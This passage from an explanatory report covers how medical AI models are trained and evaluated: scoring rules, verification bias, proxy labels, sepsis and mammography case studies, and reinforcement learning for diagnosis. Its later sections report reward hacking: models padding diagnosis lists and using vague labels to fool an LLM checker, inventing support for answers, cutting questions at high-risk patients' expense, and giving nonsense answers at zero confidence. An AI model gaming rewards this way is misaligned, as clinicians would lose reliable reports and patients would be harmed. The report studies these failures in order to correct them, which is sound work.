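Once the labels exist, the developer trains the model to give each patient a probability $p$ of a heart attack. Let $y$ be 1 if the patient turned out to be having one and 0 otherwise. Two common penalties for the gap between them are

$$\text{log loss} = -\big[y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2$$

Lower is better for both. They are called proper scoring rules because a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. To see why, take a large group of patients with the same findings, of whom a share $q$ are having heart attacks. If the model gives them all the probability $p$, its average Brier score is

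$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model. The term $(p-q)^2$ is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so neither exaggeration nor false reassurance can lower the average loss. For log loss, the average is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$. Its slope is $-q/p+(1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p = q$.

Many reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. The simplest is the absolute error, $|p-y|$. The table compares it with the proper rules for a group in which 20% of patients are having heart attacks.

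| Probability the model gives | Average log loss | Average Brier score | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.93 | 0.196 | **0.21** |
| 6% | 0.61 | 0.180 | 0.24 |
| 20% | **0.50** | **0.160** | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

A model trained on absolute error would do best by predicting zero risk for this group. In the earlier example, RLHF with unbiased raters pushed a calibrated model to the 6% in the second row. Training on either proper scoring rule would push the prediction back toward the calibrated value.

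Proper scoring rules also reward a model for distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. The calibrated but useless model that gives all 10,000 patients a 3% risk has an average log loss of 0.135. A model that identifies 1,000 patients with a true risk of 21% and 9,000 with a true risk of 1% has a lower average log loss of 0.102.

The two rules differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a patient is having a heart attack, lowering the model's estimate from 1% to 0.1% raises the log loss from 4.6 to 6.9 but the Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.998. Training with log loss therefore corrects confident mistakes more strongly when the labels are right, but it also gives wrong labels more influence on the model.

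Developers can undo all this without noticing. Heart attacks are rare, so developers often balance the training data until half the patients are ill, and the model's probabilities then describe that artificial population. To correct them for a department where 3% of patients are ill, developers multiply the model's odds by 0.03/0.97. A predicted risk of 40% then becomes about 2%, which is the threshold for a work-up in the example. A flexible model can also memorise its training patients and become overconfident about new ones, so developers still have to check its calibration on patients it hasn't seen.

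The guarantee applies only to the labels. If the records list a patient as healthy when he was having a heart attack, a model scores best by repeating the error.

### Patients nobody tested

Suppose clinicians in the emergency department test 2,000 of the 10,000 patients and find 240 of the 300 heart attacks. The other 60 are among the 8,000 untested patients, all of whom the records list as healthy.

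| | Tested | Not tested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| No heart attack | 1,760 | 7,940 | 9,700 |
| Heart attack according to the records | 240 | 0 | 240 |

A model that simply copies the clinicians would flag the 2,000 patients they chose to test. Judged by the records, it would catch all 240 heart attacks, a sensitivity of 100%, but its real sensitivity would be 80% (240 of 300). A better model might also flag 2,000 patients, catching 228 of the heart attacks that clinicians found and 45 of those they missed. Its real sensitivity would be 91% (273 of 300), but judged by the records it would be 95%, below the first model's 100%, and its 45 most valuable alarms would count as false. A developer who relied on the records would choose the first model, even though it catches fewer heart attacks.

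Epidemiologists call this verification bias, and it results from selective labels. It affects training as well as testing. Suppose the untested patients include 200 older people with mild pain, 20 of whom are having heart attacks. Their true risk is 10%, but all 200 are labeled 0, so log loss and the Brier score both reward the model for predicting a risk near zero.

Leaving the untested patients out of the training data isn't a safe fix either. Among the tested, 12% are having heart attacks, compared with 0.75% of the untested. Some of that difference comes from signs that clinicians saw but the record doesn't contain, such as grey skin or sweating. A model trained only on tested patients would therefore overestimate the risk of untested patients whose records look similar.

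The direct remedy is to find out what happened to some of the untested patients. If the department picks 800 of the 8,000 at random and follows them up, it should find about 6 missed heart attacks. Each patient in the sample stands for 10, so the estimate is 60 missed heart attacks, which gives the copying model a sensitivity of 240 out of 300, or 80%. With only 6 cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 22 to 130 missed heart attacks, or a sensitivity between 65% and 92%. The department can narrow this interval by following up a larger share of the untested patients who seem most at risk. If it follows up half of them, each missed case in that group counts as two. The department can weight patients the same way when it trains a model on their outcomes.

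The follow-up has to include people who died at home or went to another hospital. Otherwise the sample will be missing the outcomes it was meant to add.

### Heart attacks that doctors didn't suspect

Mullainathan and Obermeyer faced this problem with records from 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on 16,405 facts about each patient that were available at the start of the visit. For patients whom doctors had tested, the label was whether the patient received a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery within ten days. They took either procedure as a sign that the test had found a blockage worth treating.

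Doctors ordered tests in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to treatment. The model separated the useful tests from the rest quite well. Among new patients who had been tested, 1% of those in the lowest tenth of predicted risk needed treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. The researchers estimated that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life they saved.

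The untested patients were harder to judge. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that testing everyone at high predicted risk would have found 2,738 more positives, about ten times the 266 that doctors found in that part of the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this implausible. When they added electrocardiograms for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients, which showed that the doctors had information the model lacked.

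The researchers therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. Of these patients, 1.1% had a major cardiac event or died, which is below the 2% at which clinical guidelines recommend considering a test. In the group with the highest predicted risk, the rate was 15.6%, though some of those events may have been unrelated to a missed blockage. When the researchers counted only laboratory-confirmed heart damage and dangerous heart rhythms, the rate in this group was 4.9%, and 3.3% of the group died. But the hospital probably missed some non-fatal events, because it learned of them only when patients came back to the same health system.

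The doctors seem to have missed the danger to these patients, rather than recognised it and thought them too frail for surgery. The untested high-risk patients were 58.5 years old on average, close to the 57.8 of patients who were tested, while patients with a recorded reason to avoid treatment averaged 68.5. Many of the high-risk patients hadn't even had an electrocardiogram, which doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble.

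The best evidence comes from comparing hospital shifts. Doctors on some shifts order more tests than doctors on others, and patients don't choose their shift on that basis. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year, a relative reduction of 32%. Among all patients, more testing made no clear difference. The data come from one hospital, and a comparison between shifts is weaker than a randomised trial, but it avoids the problem of missing labels because it compares how patients fared rather than what doctors recorded.

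The study also found that doctors gave too much weight to chest pain. A model trained on their choices, or on their preferences between two answers, would probably have learned to do the same.

### Choosing which outcome to predict

A label can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, an algorithm that American health systems used to decide which patients should get extra help with complex illnesses. It had learned to predict how much each patient's care would cost, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same risk score.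 The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Cost was a proxy label for need. No scoring rule can detect this substitution, because the predictions of cost were good. Detecting it requires asking what must happen before a patient gets a positive label. For a stroke to appear in hospital records, for example, the patient must have the stroke, seek care and get the right diagnosis. *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) found that accidental injuries and colon cancer screening were among the strongest predictors of a recorded stroke. Neither has much to do with the brain, but both probably identify people who go to the doctor often.

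A better choice of label can also teach a model something that clinicians' readings leave out. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) studied people with or at risk of knee arthritis. Black patients reported more pain than other patients whose X-rays radiologists had graded as equally severe. One explanation was that the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress. The researchers trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain, rather than the radiologist's grade, from the X-ray.

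The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, and the network's predictions for 43%. Since the network's only input was the image, much of the unexplained pain must have had a trace there that the standard grades don't capture. Training a network to reproduce those grades would not have rewarded detecting it. The study doesn't show which features the network used, or that surgery would relieve pain in patients with high scores, so surgeons can't yet treat a high score as a reason to operate.

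Pain counts as a verified outcome here, even though patients report it themselves, because their reports are the best evidence of how much their knees hurt. The patients were not asked which reading of the X-ray they preferred.

### Delay, treatment and shortcuts

Some outcomes take years to measure. In mammography, the most useful check on screening is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Kristina Lång, a radiologist at Lund University, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that these are "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". Mortality matters most, but measuring it would take much longer, and by then hospitals would have replaced the scanners, the treatments and probably the model. Developers usually have to choose between an early outcome that is less important and a later one that reflects outdated equipment and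 care.

Treatment causes a different problem because it changes the outcome that the model is supposed to predict. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Their death rate was lower because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital using the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients in most danger. In the chest-pain example, a model trained on deaths could make the same mistake with patients whose blocked arteries had been opened in time. Training the model to predict the blockage instead avoids this mistake.

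Models can also predict the right label for the wrong reason. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from different hospital systems. About a third of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. A network could tell which of these systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Sorting the images by hospital system alone would have scored 0.86 for detecting pneumonia, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

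A model that relies on this kind of shortcut passes tests on more images from the same hospitals but tends to fail at a new hospital. A more basic precaution is to exclude anything that wasn't known when the decision was made. Mullainathan and Obermeyer left out doctors' notes because a doctor can finish them after the visit.

### The mammography trial

The strongest current evidence for a narrow system of this kind comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening. It used Transpara, commercial software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and scores the examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in the AI group, one radiologist read examinations scored as low or intermediate risk, and two read the high-risk ones with the software's marks to help them.

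The developers of Transpara, a neural network for images, trained it to find cancer rather than to please a reader. They have not fully disclosed information about its labels. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* reports that the data for version 1.5 included about 200,000 mammograms, 10,000 of them malignant and 5,000 benign. *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* reports over a million images for version 1.6, more than 20,000 of them with cancer. MASAI used version 1.7. The database is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how the company established which images showed cancer and which were normal.

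Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for about 106,000 women.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced them. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it did. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening with AI also detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

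The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers don't fall. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within the two years. Some would have appeared at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused trouble. The European panel thinks the extra detections are a real benefit because most were small, invasive cancers that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, although slow-growing cancers can also fit this description. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group, 75 against 89, which is encouraging but could be due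 to chance.

In MASAI, a supervised system saved a great deal of work without any measurable loss of safety, while radiologists still read every image. The trial didn't compare training methods, so its result can't be credited to the labels alone. It does show what a supervised system can achieve when the task is narrow, the archive is large and tissue samples can confirm the disease.

The labels may also explain where the software improves. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 with the newer 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. It gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. We would expect this pattern if the training data consist mostly of cancers that radiologists already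 catch. Another possible reason is that many interval cancers are not visible on the screening mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined 119 screening mammograms that preceded interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 31%.

Testing women whom screening has cleared can help us learn more about missed cancers. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial that invited women whose mammograms had been read as normal but whose AI score was in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned some of them to an MRI scan. Such a trial produces labels for cases that ordinary practice leaves unlabeled.

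### The sepsis model that predicted what doctors already knew

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it is easier to treat early. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital software, released a model that reads patients' records every 15 minutes and warns of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

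Wong and colleagues measured the model's area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. They found an AUC of 0.63, not far above guessing, whereas Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

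Much of the difference came from the labels. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who led the evaluation, said that the model had learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The model also used antibiotics as an input, although a doctor who prescribes them for suspected sepsis no longer needs an alert. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and counted only scores from before clinicians acted.

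Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides were using different definitions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from tests elsewhere that range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

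Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis as the label, and each hospital retrains it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one's between 0.65 and 0.84. With each model set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

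Better labels probably account for some of this improvement, but Epic also changed the type of model and added the local training, so the study can't show how much. Hospitals still need to set their own alert thresholds, because the score that caught 60% of cases was 14 in one health system and 37 in another. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

The new labels can also be wrong. The clinical definition counts an infection only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated is recorded as not having had it, the same problem as with chest pain. Once the model is in use, an alert may also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which help the patient meet the definition, so a wrong alert can appear correct. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after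 the new model arrived. That is reassuring, although all four health systems had already been using the old model.

### Where outcome labels run out

Sepsis also has no settled reference standard. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new Epic model silently on 198,494 visits in Massachusetts and scored it against three official definitions of sepsis.

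| Definition | Patients with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, used mainly in research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1, used to grade hospitals | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, used in public health | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The patients and the scores were the same, but sepsis was more than twice as common under one definition as under another. The cut-off time also mattered. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, which is often the first sign that someone suspects sepsis. A developer can't discover which definition is true, but it can name the one it trained on and report results under the others, so that a hospital can see how much the results depend on the definition. Developers should do the same for depression and other diagnoses that experts define by written criteria.

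Rare diseases provide too few verified outcomes for both training and testing. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a health system with a million patients has about ten cases. If all ten are used for testing and the model catches nine, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to nearly 100%, and no cases are left for training. Hospitals can pool their records, but there are thousands of rare diseases, and a separate model for each isn't practical. *Large Language Models for Disease Diagnosis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier diagnostic networks needed extensive labelled data and could do only the task they were trained for. A language model has at least been trained on textbooks and case reports about diseases for which a given hospital has no cases.

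Direct training also struggles with conversation. A verified outcome shows that the man was having a heart attack, but not whether his doctor should have asked about breathlessness before family history, or which of twenty questions led to the diagnosis. A developer can train a model to imitate the doctor's questions, but then the labels are again one clinician's choices. Old transcripts don't help find better questions either, because they don't include patients' answers to questions nobody asked.

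## Use reinforcement learning with checkable answers or scoring criteria

A simulated patient can answer questions that no doctor asked the real patient, so a language model can work through the same case several times, asking different questions each time. A program then checks each final diagnosis against the known one. This lets reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards train the model to reason and ask questions, which it can't learn from a list of patients' outcomes alone.

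### How a checked diagnosis becomes a reward

In the simplest version, the developer shows the model a past case without its diagnosis and gives each attempt 1 point for naming the right disease and 0 otherwise. GRPO or a similar algorithm then reinforces everything the model wrote in the successful attempts, including its reasoning.

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach reasoning, but only if someone has written out the reasoning for the model to imitate. With reinforcement learning, the developer needs only the correct diagnosis to check the model's answer, and the model practises reasoning it generated itself. But each reward carries little information, because a long chain of reasoning receives only a single 1 or 0. For a plain forecast, such as the probability of a heart attack given a fixed record, supervised training on outcomes is simpler and learns more from each case. *Narrow Decision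 Models* (2026) recommends reinforcement learning where the developer sees only the result of the action the model took. For example, if software sends a message to the wrong department, the reply shows that the choice was wrong but not which department was right.

*HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024), an early medical example, introduced a set of medical problems with checkable answers and a verifier to check the model's answers. The developers first taught the model to reason at length, then improved it with reinforcement learning, and reported strong results on medical benchmarks.

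A diagnosis is harder to check than a sum, because the checker must accept "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction" but reject "heart disease" as too vague. The checker is therefore often another language model, which the model in training can learn to exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 959 pathology cases to list possible diagnoses, request tests and then settle on an answer. They describe models raising their scores by adding rare diseases to every list in case one is right, and by giving labels so broad that the checker accepts them for many different diseases.

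The researchers added a penalty for diagnoses that contradict the facts of the case. They also had the checker compare each proposed diagnosis with the wrong ones that the original doctors had considered, and penalised a label that matched most of those too. Finally, they made the reward depend on where the correct diagnosis stood in the list:

$$R = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

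Here $n$ is the length of the list, $i$ is the position of the correct diagnosis, and $\tau$ controls how quickly the reward falls from one position to the next. With $\tau = 1.5$, the reward is 1 if the correct diagnosis is the only one listed, 0.56 if it is first of three, and 0.15 if it is last of three. A reward of 1 for any list containing the correct diagnosis produced lists of 9.6 diseases on average, and the model's final diagnosis was correct in 31.4% of cases. The graded reward, with a lower $\tau$ before the test results and a higher one after them, shortened the lists to an average of 7.4 diseases and raised accuracy to 38.2%.

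Those accuracy figures come from other language models acting as judges. Hua and colleagues compared the judges with one human expert on 50 cases and found substantial agreement, with a kappa of 0.72 for whether the list contained the right diagnosis and 0.65 for whether the final diagnosis was right. The judges differed from the expert most on the final diagnosis, where the distinctions between related diseases are finest.

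### What stands behind the answer key

A reward computed by a program is only as good as the answers the program checks against. Most medical projects take those answers from exam questions, hospital codes or published case reports rather than from verified outcomes in unselected patients.

An exam question describes a patient who may be fictional, gives the findings needed to reach the answer, and offers a few options, one of them correct. *Clinical-R1* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on medical licensing questions. Rewarding mainly the correct option raised the model's accuracy on new questions from 42.0% to 50.4%. But the average number of unsupported or fabricated claims in an answer, as counted by language models, rose from 0.69 to 1.21. Longer answers don't explain this increase, because the number of accurate medical claims rose by only 7%. The reward didn't depend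 on whether the reasoning was true, so inventing support for a correct option didn't lower it.

Gu and colleagues then added points for separating the analysis from the conclusion and for referring back to the analysis. Accuracy reached 52.4%, and fabricated claims fell to 1.06, still above their starting level. A model can earn the extra points by following this structure without reasoning well.

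Hospital records describe real patients, but the recorded diagnosis may be weak evidence of what a patient had. In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 3,700 intensive-care cases, using the hospital's cardiac diagnosis codes as the correct answers. Half of the reward depended on whether a separate model found support for the reasoning in the patient's record or in retrieved documents. For a small Llama model, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. Its diagnostic score, which combines the share of its suggestions that were correct with the share of correct diagnoses it found, rose from 37.0 to 54.5 out of 100, compared with 49.1 after supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence that a reward can make a model use the record, but weaker evidence of diagnostic accuracy, because the codes include the hospital's mistakes.

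Diagnoses in published case reports are usually better established, often by tissue or genetic tests. But doctors publish cases because they are unusual, and seldom publish the ones they never solved. A model trained only on reports of rare diseases would seldom be rewarded for considering common conditions such as acid reflux. Even if it learns to investigate well, its probabilities will reflect how often diseases appear in journals rather than in an emergency department.

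### Practice in choosing questions

In *TrustMed-RL*, Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated, interactive cases built from published reports of rare diseases. Each case separates what the patient could say from what an examination or test would reveal. The model can question the patient, choose from 21 physical examinations and 42 tests, consult eight specialist departments and search the medical literature. A case typically takes 20 to 30 decisions. The researchers first fine-tuned an open model on consultations written by stronger models, then let it practise, with nine attempts at each case.

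A correct diagnosis earned more if the model had obtained the evidence for it. For cases with images, the reward was

$$R = d\,\big(0.10 + 0.90\sqrt{c}\big)$$

where $d$ is the credit for the diagnosis, from 0 to 1, and $c$ is the share of the available image records for which the model had obtained a specialist's report. A correct diagnosis therefore earned 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them and 1 with all of them. Reports without a correct diagnosis earned nothing.

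After reinforcement learning, the model found the diagnosis in 37.1% of 2,500 test cases, compared with 24.7% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 16.3% before either kind of training. OpenAI's GPT-5, which was not trained in this simulator, reached 54.2%. When a diagnosis counted only if the model had also obtained at least half of the test findings, the scores were 32.5% for the trained model, 18.8% for the supervised version and 43.2% for GPT-5. The gain is large for a small model, but judging by this test, a hospital would still do better with a stronger general model.

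The training also had drawbacks. In some cases the researchers returned an image of the wrong part of the body. The supervised model detected 73.3% of these errors, but after reinforcement learning it detected only 52.6%. The number of turns spent on examinations and tests rose from about 10 to 18 per case. The simulator limits how many tests a model may order, but the formula above subtracts nothing for the pain, delay or radiation a test may involve.

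In *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model, DxDirector-7B, to reach a diagnosis with little work from physicians. The model starts from a vague complaint and decides at each step whether to reason for itself or ask a physician to examine or test the patient. Among steps that led to equally correct answers, the reward favoured those that made less work for physicians. The researchers call this training "preference optimization", although the preferences came from an answer key and a count of the work rather than from raters. In a trial with 160 real cases from a Chinese hospital, specialists judged that the model could stand in for them in 60% to 75% of cases in many departments. The cases were spread over nine departments, so each department's figure is based on few patients.

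### When only the final action counts

Penalizing a model for each question it asks is reasonable, but the model may respond by asking too few. This is hard to detect with real cases because nobody knows how many questions were worth asking. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) therefore invented three clinical tasks for which they could calculate the best strategy exactly.

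In the diagnostic task, a patient has chest or abdominal pain, and the model can ask about 18 findings before choosing among five actions, from routine care to emergency treatment. In the dosing task, the model can ask about up to six findings and picks one of three levels of blood-thinning treatment, weighing the risk of clots against the risk of bleeding. In the refill task, it decides whether to renew, change or refuse a prescription, or refer the patient to someone else. A simulator holds each patient's hidden condition and answers every question truthfully. The reward is the value of the final action for that patient, minus 0.03 for each question, so an action worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81.

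The researchers trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, with GRPO. One version received only this reward. Another earned extra credit in training, but not in testing, for reducing uncertainty about the patient's condition:

$$R_{\text{train}} = U - 0.03\,n + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(H_{t-1} - H_t\big)$$

Here $U$ is the value of the action, $n$ is the number of questions, and $\lambda$ sets the value of information. $H_t$ is the entropy after question $t$, a measure of the remaining uncertainty that is zero when the answers have settled the patient's condition. Suppose an answer changes the probabilities of two conditions from 50% each to 90% and 10%, which lowers the entropy by 0.37. With $\lambda = 0.2$ this adds 0.074 points, more than the penalty for asking. With $\lambda = 0.03$ it adds only 0.011, so asking still loses points overall.

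The table gives the test results, all scored without the extra credit.

| Task and training | Average reward | Reward in high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis:** before training | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Final action only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| With information credit (λ = 0.2) | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| **Dosing:** before training | −0.022 | 0.396 | 2.8 |
| Final action only | −0.012 | 0.627 | 1.4 |
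| With information credit (λ = 0.1) | −0.036 | 0.556 | 2.7 |
| **Refills:** before training | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Then final action only | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Then with information credit | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

In all three tasks, rewarding only the final action raised the average reward and cut the number of questions. In the diagnostic task, it also lowered the reward in high-risk cases. One of these patients had abdominal pain and needed emergency treatment. The best strategy is to ask for four findings and then treat, which earns 0.83. In six of twelve attempts, the trained model asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, which earned 0.17.

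The average score can rise despite such failures because emergencies are rare. Dropping one question from each of the 60 test cases adds 1.8 points to the model's total, while admitting both emergency patients instead of treating them subtracts 1.5. The average therefore rises if the other 58 patients fare as well as before.

The reward doesn't favor this shortcut, since the best strategy under the same reward is to ask 3.9 questions. Murphy and Saenz attribute the shortcut to GRPO learning from a whole conversation at once, which means the final score doesn't show which question mattered. A model that uses the answers poorly also gains little by asking, so asking fewer questions is probably the easiest way to increase its reward.

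Information credit helped in the diagnostic task, most clearly among 35 moderate-risk patients. At least one of twelve attempts came close to the best possible result for 67% of them, compared with 38% when training rewarded only the final action. The evidence on emergencies is much weaker, because the test set contained only two high-risk cases. That is enough to show that the failure can happen, but not to estimate how often. The gain in average reward across three training runs was modest, and the ranges overlapped.

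A more radical version trained question-asking and decision-making separately. At its best point in training, it scored 0.248 in the two high-risk cases, but the researchers picked that point using the test cases, and the advantage had disappeared by the end. By then the model was asking 5.0 questions per case, more than the best strategy asks.

The right amount of credit also depended on the task. For dosing, the model asked 1.2 questions at $\lambda = 0.03$ and 4.1 at $\lambda = 0.2$, while the best strategy uses about 2.8. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it asked close to the right number, but its average reward was lower than before training. Questions can add little in this task, because even the best strategy beats a single fixed dose by only 0.075. Training on the final action alone raised the reward for patients at risk of clots, but this is misleading because the model had learned to treat aggressively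 after one question, which suits those patients but not the ones at risk of bleeding.

A reward for reducing uncertainty can also encourage questions that aren't useful, because an answer can make a diagnosis more certain without changing what anyone should do.

In the refill task, supervised fine-tuning taught the model to ask more questions, which improved its results in high-risk cases. Reinforcement learning, with or without information credit, then undid this and left the reward in those cases below the untrained model's. A developer who looked only at the average would have released the version that was worst for high-risk patients.

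Murphy and Saenz also tested whether reinforcement learning could repair poor supervised data. They removed 70% of the high-risk examples before fine-tuning, and the resulting model scored −0.285 on 14 high-risk test cases. Reinforcement learning with information credit raised the score to 0.092. But before this training, at least one of twelve attempts came close to the best result in every high-risk case, and afterwards that happened in only 14% of the cases. When they removed all the high-risk examples, the fine-tuned model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning would have had no successful attempts to reinforce. The supervised data therefore needs to include rare emergencies from the start.

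All the patients were simulated, the researchers chose the value of each action themselves, and they ran every experiment except the main diagnostic comparison only once. A larger model might use the answers better and so have less reason to stop asking questions. But developers can still do the essential check on any system, which is to report the number of questions and the results in high-risk cases separately from the average.

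### Why a right-or-wrong reward ignores confidence

Suppose 70% of patients with the same findings have disease A and 30% have disease B. If a correct diagnosis earns 1 point, a model that always answers "A" averages 0.7 points per patient. Adding "certainly" or "probably" to the answer doesn't change the reward.

The reward also affects how often the model names each disease. Answering "A" earns an average reward of 0.7 and answering "B" earns 0.3, so training shifts probability towards "A" until the model names it nearly every time. *Narrow Decision Models* therefore predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, because the reward doesn't penalise guessing.

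It proposes asking the model to state its confidence $q$ and subtracting a Brier penalty, the squared gap between that confidence and the result. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the formula, with $a = 1$ for a correct answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the average reward works out as

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

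The second term is zero only when the model states the true probability. The remaining term, $p^2$, is largest for the most probable answer. The model therefore scores best when it names the more likely disease and states its true probability.

| Answer and stated confidence | Average right-or-wrong reward | Average reward with the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A, 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| A, 70% | 0.70 | **0.49** |
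| A, 50% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| B, 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can give a nonsensical answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that this happened with a small model trained on the Brier score alone, which got almost none of its general-knowledge questions right but was almost perfectly calibrated. With three other rewards, the model got 62% to 63% of the medium-difficulty questions right.

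Log loss, the other common proper scoring rule, doesn't work safely in this combination because it has no upper limit. If the most probable answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that gives it with 60% confidence gets an average of 0.60 for correctness minus 0.67 in log loss, for a total of −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores higher, at 0. Under the Brier version, the honest answer scores 0.36, so it beats the deliberately wrong one.

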